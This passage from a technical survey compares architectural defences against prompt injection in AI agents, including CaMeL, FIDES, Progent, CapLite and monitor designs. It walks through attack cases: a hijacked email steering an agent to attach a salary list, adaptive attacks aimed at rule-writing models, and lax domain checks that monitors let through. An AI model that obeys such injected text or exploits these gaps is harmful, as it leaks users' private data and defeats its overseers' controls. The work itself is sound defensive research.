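Now suppose an attacker has taken over Dana's account and written a polite email about the budget that asks for the salary list. The reader does its job and returns the name of the salary list. The program's values then have these labels:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| dana | The user's address book | No restriction |
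| email | Dana's account | The user and Dana |
| name | The reader's answer, based on the email | The user and Dana |
| file, if the email is honest | The budget document in the file store, chosen by name | The user, Dana and the finance team |
| file, after the attack | The salary list in the file store, chosen by name | The user and the personnel department |

The policy for the sending tool requires that every recipient be allowed to read the attachment. Dana isn't allowed to read the salary list, so the interpreter blocks the last call. This didn't require anyone to recognise the email as an attack, and a classifier might well have let it through. If the email had also contained an instruction to copy the file to an outside address, the file would not have been copied, because the program contains no such step.

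The attacker could still get any file that Dana is allowed to read. A stricter policy could block every attachment chosen by outside text, but it would also block the legitimate request, in which Dana's email has to determine which document is attached. CaMeL can instead ask the user to approve the call.

### FIDES and labels for trust and secrecy

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, also tracks values but lets the planner work one step at a time. Each value has a trust label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label, which lists the people who may read it. When FIDES combines two values, the result is untrusted if either value is, and only people allowed to read both values may read it.

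FIDES enforces two policies:

- A call with consequences may go ahead only if trusted information led to it.
- A call that sends information may go ahead only if everyone who receives it is allowed to read it.

An ordinary agent's planner reads untrusted emails, so the first policy would block nearly everything after the first one. FIDES therefore puts untrusted fields into variables and shows the planner only the trusted fields. A developer can require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source while letting its content depend on untrusted text.

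In some tasks, the planner's next step depends on the content of an email. Suppose the user asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any of the last three emails proposes a meeting. The planner sends the reader a question that can only be answered yes or no, and receives the answer. An injection can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction to send the salary files. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the date and time into a variable whose contents aren't passed to the planner.

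Costa and colleagues proved that this kind of tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from directly passing secret data to people who aren't allowed to read it. People can still infer secrets from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent sends a harmless note only when a salary is above some figure, the recipient learns something about the salary.

### Progent and rules for tools

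*Progent* (2025) describes a system that applies least privilege to each tool call. The developer or user writes rules that allow or forbid a tool, depending on its arguments. A rule for Dana's request might allow the sending tool only with Dana's address. The rules can also specify what the agent does after a call is blocked. The agent's model still reads the emails, so it may well follow an injection, but ordinary code blocks any call the rules don't allow.

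Progent can have a language model write the rules from the user's request and revise them as the task proceeds. This saves work, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result might cause the model to loosen the rules. The code would then enforce a rule that the attacker had influenced.

### What relative security guarantees

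The strictest guarantee would be that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. Useful assistants can't meet it. For example, a user might allow the assistant to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, including an attacker.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent whose model never obeys untrusted text. Both agents have the same plan and the same monitor, which is software that allows or refuses each call.

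An agent leaks a pair of user secrets if an attacker who sends the same emails in two runs, one with each secret, observes different results. The agent is relatively secure if the reference can also leak every pair that the agent leaks. The reference must start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker may send it different emails.

The calendar assistant passes this test because an attacker who injects an instruction to send the calendar could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. The assistant would fail if an injection also made it send a password reset code, since no email would make the reference do that.

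Dongol's main theorem concerns a fence, which is a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text and never gives them back. With a fence, any plan is relatively secure, whatever the attacker writes, under these conditions:

- The agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text.
- Each injection can trigger only a single call, to one of the withdrawn tools.
- The points at which the model obeys don't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.
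- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or whether extra messages arrived.

The application must also satisfy seven assumptions. A trusted program must carry out the plan, every call must pass through the monitor, and outside text may reach the model only after the monitor allows the read. Refused calls must have no visible effect, and the attacker must not see the agent's internal steps. A new session must clear everything the model has kept from untrusted text. Outsiders must not be able to write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers doesn't qualify as one. An answer that loads an image from the web, as in EchoLeak, would also break these assumptions.

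A fence suits a request to summarise mail, because the assistant doesn't need to send anything afterwards. But it would block Dana's request, which requires sending a document after reading an email. Under the theorem, this isn't a fault, because the reference has the same fence and fails too. A monitor that refused every call would also be relatively secure.

For tasks like Dana's, Dongol analyses user approval. If the user approves one use of the sending tool, an injection can use that approval first to send private data. Approving the exact message and recipient allows only that message to go out. The guarantee again does not cover timing, so an attacker who notices that a message arrived early might learn whether the private data matched it.

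Dongol also models labels like CaMeL's. In one example, the labels prevent every leak through the sending tool but also block the legitimate reply. In another, the plan sends a harmless 1 or 0 depending on the reader's answer, and an injection uses that choice to reveal private notes. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap, which Dongol hasn't yet analysed.

The proof checker Isabelle verified all of Dongol's theorems. The theorems are strong evidence about Dongol's model of an agent, but they cover only leaks. They don't cover an injection that makes the assistant delete a calendar without revealing anything.

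The definition can also be too permissive. If the reference lets anyone check whether a guess at a secret is right, an attacker can distinguish any two secrets by guessing one of them. An injection that reveals the whole secret at once therefore still counts as relatively secure. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rules this out, and agents with a fence satisfy it.

### What the agent can still do

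Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. They also report that it stopped every attack it was designed to stop and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. For an application that handles salary files, a drop of seven percentage points in task completion may be acceptable.

FIDES was more costly with the older GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed with no attack.

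| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Task completion fell from 84% to 50% on average across the four environments. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the completion lost to the policies, except in travel, where GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. The reasoning model o1 did better, raising completion in travel from 41% to 68%. Part of the loss is therefore due to the model and may shrink as models improve. But many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES blocks by design.

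No attack that Costa and colleagues considered genuine succeeded once the policies were enabled. This is partly due to the test setup, because they labelled as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, and a developer wouldn't have a list of the fields that attacks use.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several of these defences on 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. In each case the agent's own model also wrote the program or rules that the defence enforced.

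| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

Small models often wrote faulty programs as CaMeL's planner and faulty rules for Progent. A faulty CaMeL program doesn't run, so the user's task isn't completed. This happened in 68% of runs with one IBM model. A faulty Progent rule may allow an attack, and attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models.

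CaMeL's effect on task completion varied widely between models. Under attack, it lowered the share of tasks completed from 63.4% to 55.5% with Google's Gemma-4-12B, but from 84.4% to 36.5% with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. The 77% result is therefore a poor guide for developers using small models.

### When the plan can grow

CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own defence, uses fixed code instead of rules written by a model. The code classifies each tool from its description as either read-only or able to change something. The planner commits to all the changes before the agent reads any results. The code then allows a change only if the user's request contains every value that determines whom or what the change affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a file.

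None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks than an undefended one. Most of this gap came from small models that planned badly. CapLite also asks the user about any missing value, and Xu and colleagues counted tasks where it asked as failures. It would have to ask in the case of Dana's request, because the user didn't name the document.

Xu and colleagues also tested a version in which the planner could add changes after reading the results. The check on values stayed in place, but 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. An injection could add an action whenever the user's request already contained all the values that action needed. For example, if the user asked the agent to pay a named supplier $500, an injection in an invoice might get it to pay twice.

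Removing the check on values instead let 106 attacks through, so CapLite needs both parts. An agent that revises its plan as it works is more capable, but checking each call doesn't fully replace a fixed plan.

### Do these defences hold against adaptive attackers?

Narisetty and colleagues argued in June 2026 that researchers had tested most architectural defences against fixed attacks, repeating a mistake made with the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Proofs partly address this objection because they cover every text an attacker could write, but a proof applies only if the software and its policies match the proof's assumptions.

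Narisetty and colleagues tested one such defence, Progent, on AgentDojo, with a small Qwen model as both agent and rule writer. Their adaptive attack targeted the rule writer by presenting the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised.

| | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
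| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the static one. This is weak evidence of robustness, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge, because they used one attack template and didn't let a program revise it after each failure. The politer wording may also have made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The Workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the small model didn't follow the injections there even without a defence. Progent's developers had run their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, and about 0.5% to 4.2% succeeded.

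In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Xu and colleagues designed two attacks against CapLite's weak points and also tried them on the other defences. One asked the agent to fetch an attacker's web address with a read-only tool. It succeeded in 21 of 168 attempts against Progent and in none against CaMeL or CapLite. The other planted a record that matched the user's description of what they wanted. It succeeded in 32 of 104 attempts against Progent, two against CaMeL and none against CapLite. Small models again wrote Progent's rules in these tests, so carefully written rules might do better.

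Nobody has yet attacked these designs nearly as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked classifiers. But an attacker faces a harder problem here, because rewording an injection can't make Dana an authorised reader of the salary list.

### False summaries and wrong arguments

An injection can still affect any value that a design lets outside text supply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a reader that drafts a reply. An attacker who hijacks it can hide private data in the draft or add an injection aimed at the recipient. An attacker can also make the assistant tell its user something false, such as the wrong bank details for an invoice. CaMeL's developers state that they didn't try to prevent this.

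A developer can restrict the most dangerous values. CapLite requires the recipient and the amount to appear in the request, and FIDES can require them to come from trusted sources. The reader can also return a date or a number instead of free text. These measures would stop most theft and fraud by the assistant itself. They don't help with a summary, which has to contain free text from the email, so the user needs to see which email each statement came from.

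### Mistakes in policies and labels

Someone has to write the policies, and small errors can make them useless. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* compares four monitors on 33 versions of harmful calls. A list of permitted tools let through 27, simple checks on arguments let through 18, and more careful checks let through 6. A monitor that allowed only what each task required let through 1.

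The simple and careful checks performed equally well until the attacker varied the arguments. Then, in a simulation with up to 25 attempts per task, attacks succeeded 85% of the time against the simple checks and 31% against the careful ones. A typical attack exploits a check that looks only at how an address ends, so a rule meant for company.com also accepts notcompany.com. Developers can find many such errors by testing rules with varied arguments, which is easier than testing a classifier against every possible wording of an email.

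The labels can be wrong too. Most designs trust whatever the user types, including text that an attacker has persuaded the user to paste. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but a forgotten label would then block legitimate work.

### Too many approvals

Designs that refuse uncertain calls often pass the decision to the user, and people approve too readily, as Anthropic's test with a dangerous command showed. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* simulated a reviewer who initially catches 90% of harmful calls but catches fewer with each request. When no monitor limited the calls, a hijacked model that kept making requests always got a severe action approved. Even a reviewer whose accuracy didn't decline eventually approved one in 93% of cases.

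A developer can reduce this risk by blocking clearly forbidden calls automatically and asking the reviewer only about the rest. The same simulation assumed a monitor fitted to the task and asked the reviewer to approve actions that followed untrusted text. This cut the success rate of a fully hijacked model from 23% to 9% and required about one approval for every two ordinary tasks. The application can also refuse all further requests after a fixed number. These results depend on assumptions about the reviewer, so they show which arrangement is better but don't predict how often real users would make mistakes.

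### Putting the designs into products

There is little public evidence that companies have adopted these designs. CaMeL requires a developer to rewrite the agent, and FIDES requires a new planner. The published tests of CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and CapLite used benchmarks, so it's unclear how well the designs would handle a company's real mail.

Some controls are much easier to add. Progent can run as a proxy between the agent and its model, without any change to the agent's code. FORGE, another monitor, also works with unmodified agents. Narisetty and colleagues therefore consider fitting such controls to existing agents a solved problem, at least in prototype. Some products already have narrower restrictions, such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode.

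### Where a classifier still helps

A classifier can reduce the harm that an architectural defence permits. In the simulations from *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, the attacks that got past the best monitor used actions the task allowed, such as writing a report with false contents or adding a phishing link to a permitted email. Adding a detector and putting marks around untrusted text lowered the success rate of single attempts from about 4% to 0.3%. These additions made no difference against a fully hijacked model, which still succeeded in 23% of cases. They also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 98% to 93%.

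The email assistant could run a classifier on each email before the reader processes it. If the classifier catches an injected line with false bank details, the line never reaches the summary. CaMeL's labels wouldn't keep that line out, because the user is allowed to read both the email and the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest a detector for company knowledge bases that are too large for staff to check by hand.

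A good filter may sometimes be a better choice than an architectural defence. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly generated attacks. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases with no defence, 7.5% with the PromptArmor filter and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor but only 27.5% with CaMeL. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped just two more attacks than PromptArmor. The attacks also weren't adapted to either defence. A developer might reasonably prefer PromptArmor for an assistant that can do little damage, but not for one that can send salary files.

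A DeBERTa detector in the same test stopped as many attacks as PromptArmor, but with it the agent completed only 40% of its tasks. A developer who combines a classifier with an architectural defence can set a higher threshold for flagging inputs, because each missed attack can do less harm.
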